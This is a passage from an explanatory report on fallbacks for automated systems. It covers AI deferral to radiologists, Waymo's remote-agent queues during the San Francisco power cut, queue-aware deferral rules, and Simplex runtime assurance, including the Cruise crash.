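| Only that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |

Knowing that the AI had deferred raised accuracy by 3.5 points, perhaps because people concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult. Seeing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on average because some predictions were wrong. When people saw only a wrong prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

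Replaying past decisions can't capture this effect, because nobody told the original readers that a machine had deferred to them. The effect could be large enough to matter. If telling radiologists about a deferral changed their accuracy by 3.5 points on a third of the examinations, the overall result would move by more than 1 point, about as much as the gain in specificity that Leibig and colleagues found. The direction is harder to predict, since Bondi and colleagues do not expect their particular results to carry over to other tasks or to experts.

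Their experiment also supports Bainbridge's premise that situations hard for the machine are hard for people. Without seeing the AI's prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about chance. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them, but it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. With that mix, people would have been right on about 60%, by a rough calculation, so deferring to them would have gained only about 2 points. The volunteers whose past labels had guided the choice of what to defer were right on about 96% of photographs, most of which were easier. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because the volunteers were different people and the participants in the experiment had practised on only ten photographs.

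### What happened in working clinics

In the PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues tested a later version of the Vara software in German screening between July 2021 and February 2023. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged some examinations as normal and left the rest untagged, and radiologists could see the tags in their lists. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations normal, the software then displayed a warning and prompted a second look.

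Radiologists still read every examination, including those the AI tagged as normal. With AI support, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, though this difference could be due to chance. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on untagged ones.

The detection figures depend on a large statistical correction. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer. Some used it to get through the normal-tagged examinations quickly, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for examining suspicious images. That left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues checked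 their method in several ways and got similar results each time, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the software correcting the radiologists, rather than the reverse. The safety net showed 2,233 warnings, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses account for about 0.8 of the additional 1.0 cancers detected per 1,000 women. Radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations the software had tagged as normal.

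Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls 15% lower, and the reading workload 56.7% smaller. This calculation again replays decisions about the untagged examinations that radiologists made when they were also reading the normal-tagged ones.

The Swedish MASAI trial, the only triage study in the review by Sossavi and colleagues that was not a simulation, assigned women at random. It did not use full decision referral, because the software never decided a case by itself. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the others. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists could see the software's marks on the image.

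*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading. The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next and include some that the screening missed.

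ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did. The 12% reduction is not statistically significant. The false-positive rate was 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without.

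Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 versus 262), but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some may never have caused harm. The expert panel considers the extra detection a real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

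The MASAI trial partly eases the concern about relying on replayed decisions. Software sorted the examinations, a single radiologist read most women's scans, and the results were at least as good as with ordinary double reading. But on the most suspicious examinations, the radiologists had the software's marks to help them. The trial also had no group in which the software decided alone, so it cannot show how large the gap in competence was between the software and the radiologists. Measuring that gap would require randomly assigning the deferred cases themselves to one or the other.

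Simulations can also hide the fact that thresholds chosen on old images may not suit new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI live at 12 British sites, the scores had shifted and the thresholds needed recalibrating. Such a shift changes which cases reach the radiologist, even if the radiologist's skill stays the same.

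England's health service has begun recruiting for a much larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial is due to run for three years.

### When the doctor can overrule the machine

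Some systems send a doctor the cases that the AI considers suspicious, and the doctor's opinion is final. This can work well, as it did in Aberdeen, where de Vries and colleagues ran an AI alongside ordinary double reading of 10,889 women's mammograms. The AI flagged 1,345 examinations that the double readers had passed, and radiologists reviewed each one, usually in 30 seconds or less. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The reviewers filtered out almost all the false alarms, but it will take years of follow-up to learn whether they also dismissed some real cancers.

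A study from Yichang, a city in central China, shows how many tuberculosis cases can be missed when doctors have a veto over AI. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI readings of past chest X-rays from 93,319 patients at 39 local hospitals and health centres with the radiologists' original reports. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of the patients. The AI flagged 229 of them, including all 70 that the radiologists had identified.

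| Rule for flagging a patient | X-rays a radiologist must read | Tuberculosis cases found | Patients flagged | Share of flagged patients with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 93,319 | 70 | 679 | 10.3% |
| AI alone | none | 229 | 13,515 | 1.7% |
| Either one | 93,319 | 229 | 13,556 | 1.7% |
| Both must agree | 93,319 | 70 | 638 | 11.0% |
| Radiologist reviews what the AI flags | 13,515 | 70 to 229 | unknown | unknown |

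Requiring the AI and the radiologists to agree keeps only the 70 cases that both found and discards the 159 that only the AI found. The competence gap is large and positive when measured by cases found. But the AI alone also produces 12,718 more false alarms than requiring agreement does, or 80 for each additional case it finds. Whether the radiologists' veto does harm depends on whether finding one more case is worth 80 unnecessary follow-ups.

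A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms for each extra case found. The software treats any score above 0.35 as suspicious. If it flagged only scores above 0.75, it would find 189 cases among 4,618 patients. That is 119 more than the radiologists found, with about 32 more false alarms for each extra case. The true number of false alarms may be lower, because most of the patients whom only the AI flagged never had a follow-up test, and some may have had tuberculosis.

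The radiologists' figure of 70 also needs care. Jiang and colleagues counted a case as found only if the report's conclusion contained a term such as "tuberculosis", so a radiologist who described an abnormality without naming the disease would count as having missed it. The X-rays could also have been taken up to six months before the diagnosis. The radiologists in Yichang were doing general work in busy clinics, where they suspected tuberculosis in only 0.7% of patients. In Dhaka, where radiologists read X-rays specifically for signs of tuberculosis, they caught 89.4% of cases but wrongly flagged more than a third of the people without it. The patients in the two places differed, but much of the contrast probably reflects how readily the radiologists flagged tuberculosis rather than how well they could see it.

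For the last row of the table, replayed decisions are more likely to make the fallback look too weak than too strong. The original radiologists didn't know that an AI would flag these X-rays. A radiologist who did know might look more closely and find some of the 159 missing cases, but might also dismiss the warning after dozens of false ones. Jiang and colleagues can say only that such a system would find between 25.6% and 83.9% of the cases.

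## Fallbacks called by many systems at once

A driverless car that has stopped at a junction needs an answer within seconds, whereas a radiologist can usually leave an uncertain mammogram until later in the day. The person who answers may also be handling calls from dozens of other cars. A small team can support a large fleet because each car needs help only occasionally, and for reasons unrelated to the other cars, so the calls are spread out over time.

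A common cause, such as a storm or a power cut, removes that independence. Many cars then call within minutes of each other and have to wait. The fallback gets worse because the agents' answers arrive late, even if they are as good as ever. This is overload, one of the four parts of a fallback's shortfall.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote agent to confirm that it may go, and the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed the answers,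 and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to agents rose well above their usual volume. The cars wait until an agent answers, so some stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

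Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and were counted as needing outside help. Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected at first that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the agents. Waymo's explanation is the volume of requests. The 96% figure fits that reasonably well, since most of the cars could drive on once they had an answer or the traffic cleared, but the figure doesn't rule out connection problems in some places.

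Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At a city hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

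The dispatchers were overloaded for the same reason as Waymo's agents. They received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars. Police officers and firefighters then had to move some of the stalled cars themselves, so the city's emergency services became the fallback for Waymo's fallback when they had little capacity to spare.

SFMTA cautions that city records can't fully separate the harm done by stalled cars from the harm done by the power cut. The records do suggest that trouble began earlier than Waymo's account implies. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo blocking traffic, though that may have had nothing to do with the queue. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering new rides. It let passengers finish their trips, and cars on the road could still need an answer.

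### Why the wait grows so suddenly

A team that is usually idle more than half the time can still fall far behind. Suppose 10 agents support 1,000 cars and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. One agent can answer 120 requests an hour, so the team can answer 1,200.

On an ordinary day, each car sends one request for every two hours of driving. That makes about 500 requests an hour, which keeps the agents busy 42% of the time. If the requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula implies that about 1% of them have to wait, and those wait about 5 seconds on average.

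Now suppose a power cut makes every car send a request every six minutes of driving. With all 1,000 cars moving, that would be 10,000 requests an hour, more than eight times what the agents can answer. The queue eventually settles because waiting cars send no new requests. The point where it settles follows from *Little's law*, which states that the average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they pass through it multiplied by the average time each spends there.

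1. The system is the whole fleet, so it contains 1,000 cars. Each car repeats a cycle of driving, waiting and getting an answer.
2. The agents are never idle, so 1,200 cars an hour complete the cycle.
3. By Little's law, 1,000 = 1,200 × the length of the cycle. The cycle therefore lasts 1,000 ÷ 1,200 = 0.83 hours, or 50 minutes.
4. The car drives for six of those minutes. The other 44 pass between its request and the end of the answer, and all but 30 seconds of that is waiting.

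The same law gives the number of moving cars as 1,200 an hour × 0.1 hours = 120. The other 880 are standing still. If all the cars were driving when the power failed, about 800 would have stopped within a quarter of an hour.

The agents can keep up as long as each car drives at least about 50 minutes between requests, so demand can double from its ordinary level without causing much delay. Below 50 minutes, each minute less of driving adds a minute of waiting, so a car that drives 30 minutes between requests waits about 20. Short waits on ordinary days are a poor indicator of how close the team is to its limit.

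The company can try to shorten the wait by having each car ask less often, adding agents, or taking cars off the road. The table shows how much a twofold change in each would help, and how large a change the agents would need to keep up.

| Change | Wait after a twofold change | Needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests per car | 38 minutes | One per 50 minutes of driving, instead of one per 6 |
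| More agents | 19 minutes | 77 agents instead of 10 |
| Fewer cars | 19 minutes | 130 cars instead of 1,000 |

Halving the requests per car helps surprisingly little, because cars that spend less time waiting are soon back on the road and asking again.

Real queues can be worse than in this example, which doesn't account for stalled cars blocking each other. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some of the stalled cars in San Francisco were blocking other Waymos, so agents may have to free particular cars first. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays much longer than the shortage of agents alone would. This was speculation, and Waymo has not published the data needed to test it.

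### Fewer questions or fewer cars

In comments published by Fortune, Philip Koopman called the San Francisco jams an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He argued that Waymo could not support so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they started having trouble. The delay supports his point about timing, because a queue can fill within 15 minutes and Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged. The company seems to have accepted part of this criticism, since it now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals.

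Waymo's main remedy is instead to let the cars decide more often without asking. It said that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts, but that it was now refining them to suit its present scale. It would tell the cars when a region had lost power, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

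Whether that is an improvement depends on the competence gap at those junctions. If the agents almost always confirmed what the car was about to do, the checks caused delays and prevented few mistakes. If they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of someone, that protection is now weaker. Waymo's published accounts don't include how often agents disagreed with the cars. Agents can also approve mistakes, as the school bus incident in Austin showed. The strongest point in Waymo's favour is that the cars also get new information. A car that has been told the power is out has less reason to allow for a red light it failed to detect, so it should make better decisions on its own, as well as more of them.

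But a message about a power cut does not help in a flood. When heavy rain reached the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, Waymo relied on having fewer cars on the road: it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. For the next storm, five days later, Waymo agreed to pause in advance, according to St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026).

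Pausing service early is the more cautious remedy because it doesn't require the cars to be right more often. But each pause means losing a day's service, and it requires a forecast. An earthquake, the case that worries Koopman most, would come without one. Every car would then be on the road when the calls began, and waiting in a lane is a poor safe state.

### What companies disclose about their agents

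As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that the agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a US-based event response team can move a stopped car.

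If each request took 30 seconds, as in the example, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour. The 829 cars that entered the blacked-out area would have used nearly all of that capacity if they had all been driving at once and each had sent a request every six minutes. The real handling time is not public, so this is only a rough indication of how a local event could occupy a global team. A shared team can assign more agents to one city's emergency, but cars in every other city would then wait longer too.

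A better estimate would require the number of requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies in its inquiry refused to disclose how often agents help their cars. Waymo was the only one with agents abroad, who make up half of its remote workforce. The agents abroad need a local driving licence but not an American one.

The companies were more open about *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Typical one-way figures ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional, where signals took much longer to reach the agent than to return. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Senator Edward J. Markey's office considers these delays a serious safety concern, and they could matter if the scene changes while an agent is answering. But latency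 doesn't include time spent waiting for a free agent. The 44-minute wait in the example is about 10,000 times as long as Waymo's median latency of 250 milliseconds for agents abroad.

San Francisco's officials have focused on capacity. SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. At the March 2026 hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the roughly 50 minutes a dispatcher had spent on the hotline with the 30 seconds a new state law requires. He wanted Waymo to be able to call in many more workers in an emergency. Based on the numbers in the example, Waymo might need several times its usual workforce, and those workers would need to start within minutes.

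### Deferral rules that take the queue into account

The rule for a single case, given earlier, assigns a fixed penalty *c* to each call to the fallback. In a queue, the penalty rises with the number of cases already waiting, and part of it falls on other cases. Ten agents who take 30 seconds per request finish one every 3 seconds on average. An unnecessary request therefore adds about 3 seconds to the wait for each request behind it until the queue clears. If 1,000 more requests join before then, the other cars wait a combined 50 minutes longer.

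Most methods for learning to defer ignore how many cases each expert can handle. They would send every case to one expert if that person were better than the classifier and all the other experts. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) limits the number of cases each expert can take from a batch, such as a day's work. Its method estimates each expert's chance of being right on each case, then looks for the assignment of the whole batch with the best expected result within those limits. In tests on synthetic bank account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average.

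The researchers also give a reason not to follow Mozannar and Sontag in training the classifier around its experts. A classifier that has specialised in the cases it keeps will be especially weak on the ones it was meant to defer, and it will have to decide those too if the experts are suddenly unavailable.

A daily limit caps how many cases each person gets in a day, but those cases could still all arrive in the same ten minutes. The method assigns work once the whole batch is available, and it doesn't account for arrival times or waiting. That may suit a fraud team, which can work through yesterday's alerts, but not cars stopped at junctions.

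*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models the wait for human review on social media platforms, where software sorts the posts and people review the doubtful ones. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts each. Platforms commonly send a post for review if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng show that this wastes reviewers' time in quiet periods and overloads them in busy ones. Their rule sends a post for review only if the expected harm of leaving it to the software outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. The rule allows the mix of posts and the number of reviewers to change over time, so it can cope with some kinds of surge.

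Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best possible rule for a language model backed by a queue of experts:

> defer if the expected cost of the model's error > the cost of the review + the future cost of making the queue longer

The last term usually makes the rule more reluctant to defer as the backlog grows, and when the queue is full the model has to answer by itself. In tests on medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference if the experts cleared each case before the next one arrived, but it became essential once cases piled up. The method also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, which it learns only from the cases that experts review. If it stops deferring, it can no longer find out whether stopping was safe.

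Both queueing methods assume that the human is always right, so the only drawbacks of deferring are delay and the price of a review. This simplification is useful for studying delay, but the evidence from drivers and doctors shows that it is far from true. Saketos and colleagues also assume that each case is independent of the one before and that the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence never changes, which is more troublesome for a power cut.

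Both parts of that assumption fail when the requests share a cause. When the first cars request help with dark signals, a rule based on ordinary traffic will underestimate the coming queue and defer too much. Once the queue is long, the rule will have the cars act on their own decisions, based on accuracy measured on ordinary days. If the event has also made those decisions less accurate, as a flooded street might, the rule will hand control back to the cars when they are least able to decide well.

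## Simple backup controllers and safe stops

The drivers, radiologists and remote agents described so far all had to do some of the primary controller's job, so a large competence gap meant more mistakes. Control engineers often use a fallback that only has to keep the system safe. If they can prove that it will, its weakness at everything else causes delays or inconvenience but doesn't put anyone in danger.

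Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out this idea in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The resulting design is called the *Simplex architecture*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha's example was a program that sorts a list. A fast, complicated, unverified program sorts the list first, and the system runs a simple check on the result. If the result is wrong, the system discards it and sorts the list again with a slow method that has been proved correct. The final list is always in order, however bad the fast program is, and the slow method determines only the worst-case speed.

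*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's work, uses a standard formula for reliability. If a controller fails at an average rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). Suppose a complex driving program fails on average once in 1,000 hours. Its chance of completing a ten-hour shift without failing is 99.0%, so in a fleet of 3,000 cars about 30 would fail on every shift. With a Simplex design, those failures do harm only if the check or the backup fails too, so engineers can concentrate on making those two small parts reliable.

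### Switching while the backup can still cope

A car can't undo bad driving the way a sorting program can throw away a bad result, so the switch to the backup has to come before the harm. Each backup has a *recoverable region*, the set of states from which it can still keep the system safe. A car 10 metres from a wall at motorway speed is already outside the recoverable region of any backup that relies on brakes, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

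*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) gives the parts in symbols. The state *x* is a list of numbers, such as the car's position and speed. The complex controller is *C*ₚ, the simple backup is *C*ₐ, and a decision module chooses between them. With *R* for the recoverable region, the system works like this:

1. Before the system goes into service, engineers build *C*ₐ and work out *R*.
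2. In operation, *C*ₚ proposes an action.
3. The decision module predicts every state that the system could reach if it took that action for a short time Δ. This time covers the wait until the next check plus the delay before the backup takes effect.
4. If all those states lie inside *R*, the action goes ahead. Otherwise *C*ₐ takes over.
5. Once the system is safe and stable again, the decision module can return control to *C*ₚ.

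The switching condition is therefore:

> let *C*ₚ act only if Reach(*x*, *C*ₚ(*x*), Δ) ⊆ *R*; otherwise switch to *C*ₐ

Here "Reach" is the set of predicted states. To prove safety, suppose the system starts inside *R*. Each time a proposed action passes the check, the system is certain to stay inside *R* until the backup could take over after the next check. So when an action first fails the check, the backup still has time to take over from a state it can handle.

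The proof assumes nothing about *C*ₚ, which could be a neural network that nobody understands. This is the main attraction for engineers who work with machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex partly because complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is still infeasible.

The autopilot of the China Airlines 747 kept control until it reached its own limit, but a Simplex system hands over at the backup's limit, however well the primary controller is doing. By design, the backup receives only situations it can handle safely, so Simplex also avoids Bainbridge's second premise, that the situations passed on are hard for the fallback too.

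### What a weaker backup costs

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and its backup can do nothing except brake in a straight line. The brakes take half a second to respond. With speed *v*, delay τ and braking rate *a*, the distance the backup needs is:

> stopping distance = *v*τ + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

A backup that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 12.5 + 62.5 = 75 metres to stop. One that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 12.5 + 104.2, or about 117 metres. Both stop short of the lorry if they take over in time, but the weaker one has to take over 42 metres earlier. At 25 m/s that is 1.7 seconds, in which the primary controller might have changed lanes and driven on. The competence gap therefore reduces performance instead of safety.

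A weaker backup can also lower the car's safe speed. If the car's sensors have a range of 100 metres, it can safely travel at up to 105 km/h with the stronger backup and 83 km/h with the weaker one. A backup that brakes at only 1 m/s² would need 325 metres to stop, so in ordinary traffic it would constantly interrupt the primary controller and make it almost useless.

Much of the research on *runtime assurance*, which means checking and overriding a controller while it works, tries to reduce this loss. Engineers can calculate one recoverable region in advance. This takes little computing power in operation, but the region has to allow for the worst conditions. The system can instead calculate the region from current conditions as it runs, which interrupts the controller less but may be too much work for a small onboard computer.

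*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two. The engineers measure in advance how well each backup recovers, and the system uses those measurements to construct the region for its current conditions. It can also switch between several backups with different strengths. In three runs with one configuration, the vehicle stayed within the safety limit of 1.0 metre from its path. A backup took control three times in all, for at most 1.05 seconds. These figures suggest that the loss in performance can be small, but three runs are too few to reveal a rare failure, so the case for safety has to come from the proof.

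### The minimal risk condition

The simplest backup for a road vehicle is to bring it to a stop, which a Level 4 car, unlike a Level 3 car, must be able to do without a person. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the *minimal risk condition* as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". A fully automated car must try to reach that state when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for, when a fault prevents it from driving, and after an accident.

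As adopted in 2022, the regulation requires the car to stop in the safest possible place and to aim to brake no harder than 4.0 m/s² unless the failure is severe. A car travelling at 25 m/s would need about 91 metres to stop at that rate, including the half-second delay from the example.

The best place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. *Minimal risk condition*, from Britain's national standards body, BSI, gives the example of a car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road, which might steer to the hard shoulder and stop gently. A slow shuttle bus in a town might do better to stop at once if its forward lidar is damaged.

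The name "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the risk need not be minimal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term only describes a stable stop and that SAE International's standard disclaims any judgement about safety. The United Nations forum that approved the first global rules for driverless systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026) uses the more modest name "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists stopping in the lane as a possible outcome, along with stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway or finding a parking spot.

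People disagree about whether a stop in a live traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition. In an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), Bryant Walker Smith imagines a car that hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find the shoulder. Stopping in its lane may be the best this car can do, but Smith thinks the driving system has failed, because the shoulder is clear and the rest of the car works. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the system can achieve, every system that can stop achieves it, and the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears. Smith would judge a stop by what a working system could have done in the same car on the same road.

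This seems right, and it matters for the records too. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal about the UN reporting rules, noted that their text did not require a report when a car stopped successfully but in an unsafe place. For example, a car that stopped on a level crossing would not have to be reported as a failure.

ISO (2024), the international standard for these stopping manoeuvres, does not cover how a car should detect a failure and decide to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the cases. In 2023, a car in San Francisco made that decision wrongly.

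### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the next few seconds in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. Times in the table are measured from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

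| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.25 s | The car begins to brake and steer away |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again, with her trapped underneath |
| 5.8 s | It detects a mismatch between its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk by moving out of traffic after certain events.

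After a collision, Cruise's software could make an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was, or, if the collision was less severe, have the car stop in the outermost lane. The choice depended on which part of the car had been hit, which the software inferred from where its sensors had placed the object just before impact. The woman was so close and so low that the lidar detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to stop in the outermost lane.

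Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software drove on to find a better place to stop. Exponent found no hardware fault or software malfunction. It concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out more.

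The car was therefore in a safe stop for about a twentieth of a second before it moved again to reach a stop that its designers considered safer. The simplest fallback, stopping in place, would have done less harm than the more sophisticated one, pulling over. Stopping in place requires almost no information about the surroundings, whereas pulling over requires the car to detect where the lane ends and what is in the way, including anything underneath the car.

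Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after any collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, and should not move at all until it is clear where everyone nearby is. The queues discussed in the previous section are less of a concern here, because collisions are much rarer than dark traffic lights. A remote agent can still give a wrong answer, as in Austin, but one who had watched the video of this crash would have had good reason to keep the car still.

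Cruise chose a similar remedy. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said the new software would have kept the car stationary.

### When stopping is the hazard

Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that public criticism of those incidents influenced the company's decision to make its cars pull over. A stopped car is safe for its passengers in most places, but it can endanger other people, as when the San Francisco power cut left a Waymo in the way of an ambulance.

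An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the crew of Air France 447 had to keep flying while they tried to work out what was wrong. A backup for an aircraft must also keep flying, and its equivalent of a safe stop is a manoeuvre such as holding level or landing at the nearest suitable place. People who stop an AI agent halfway through a task can face a milder version of this problem.

Ancel (2022) describes a NASA system for small drones that takes this approach. An independent monitor checks for rising risk and for limits the drone is about to exceed. The automation then selects one of several prepared responses, changes the autopilot's mode if necessary, and reports what it detected and which response it selected to the remote pilot. The team tested the system in simulation and in flight.

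A fallback with several options has to choose between them, so it is harder to verify than one that always does the same thing. It also has to look further ahead. A drone that hovers to avoid an obstacle is safe for now, but if it hovers too long, it may not have enough battery left to reach a landing site. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) raises the same problem for ground vehicles. Most runtime checks test whether the next manoeuvre avoids a collision and stays on the road, but not whether the vehicle can still finish its journey within its remaining budget and without entering a forbidden area. In Simplex terms, the recoverable region has to account for resources such as fuel, and it shrinks as they run out.

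### What the proof takes for granted

The proof that a Simplex system is safe holds only if the engineers' model of the system is correct, the sensors report the system's state correctly, and the switch happens on time. The braking example shows what happens when these conditions fail. Suppose the car is relying on the stronger backup, so it hands over control when it measures 75 metres to the lorry.

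| What goes wrong | Speed at which the car hits the lorry |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It stops in time |
| Model: the road is wet, and the car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 57 km/h |
| Sensing: the lorry is 10 metres closer than measured | 36 km/h |
| Timing: the switch comes half a second late | 40 km/h |
| All three | 71 km/h |

Hard cases can make all three premises less likely to hold at the same time. Heavy rain makes the road slippery, degrades the sensors and may delay the car's recognition of the lorry. Bainbridge's problem then returns in another form. The backup can handle every situation in the engineers' model, but the hardest situations may be ones the model leaves out, such as a person under the car.

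Engineers have the best answer on timing. They can measure the delays in their own hardware, work out how often the system must check its state, and add a margin. This works much less well if the backup is a person, because people's takeover times vary so much. Even with the average takeover time from the driving experiments, a car moving at 25 m/s travels 68 metres before the driver takes over.

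A wrong model is harder to guard against. Engineers can assume the worst and always plan for braking at 3 m/s², but then the car allows 42 metres more stopping distance than it needs on dry roads. Calculating the recoverable region for current conditions reduces this excess, but the proof then depends on the car's sensors detecting when the road is wet.

The weakest premise is probably that sensing is reliable, because the decision module often uses the same sensors and software as the controller it is checking. If both miss a lorry, the module never switches to the backup. Adding a second copy of the same software does not help, because it tends to make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the architecture to perception by having a learned object-recognition system cooperate with a different safety component. The hope is that different kinds of algorithms or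 sensors will fail in different situations.

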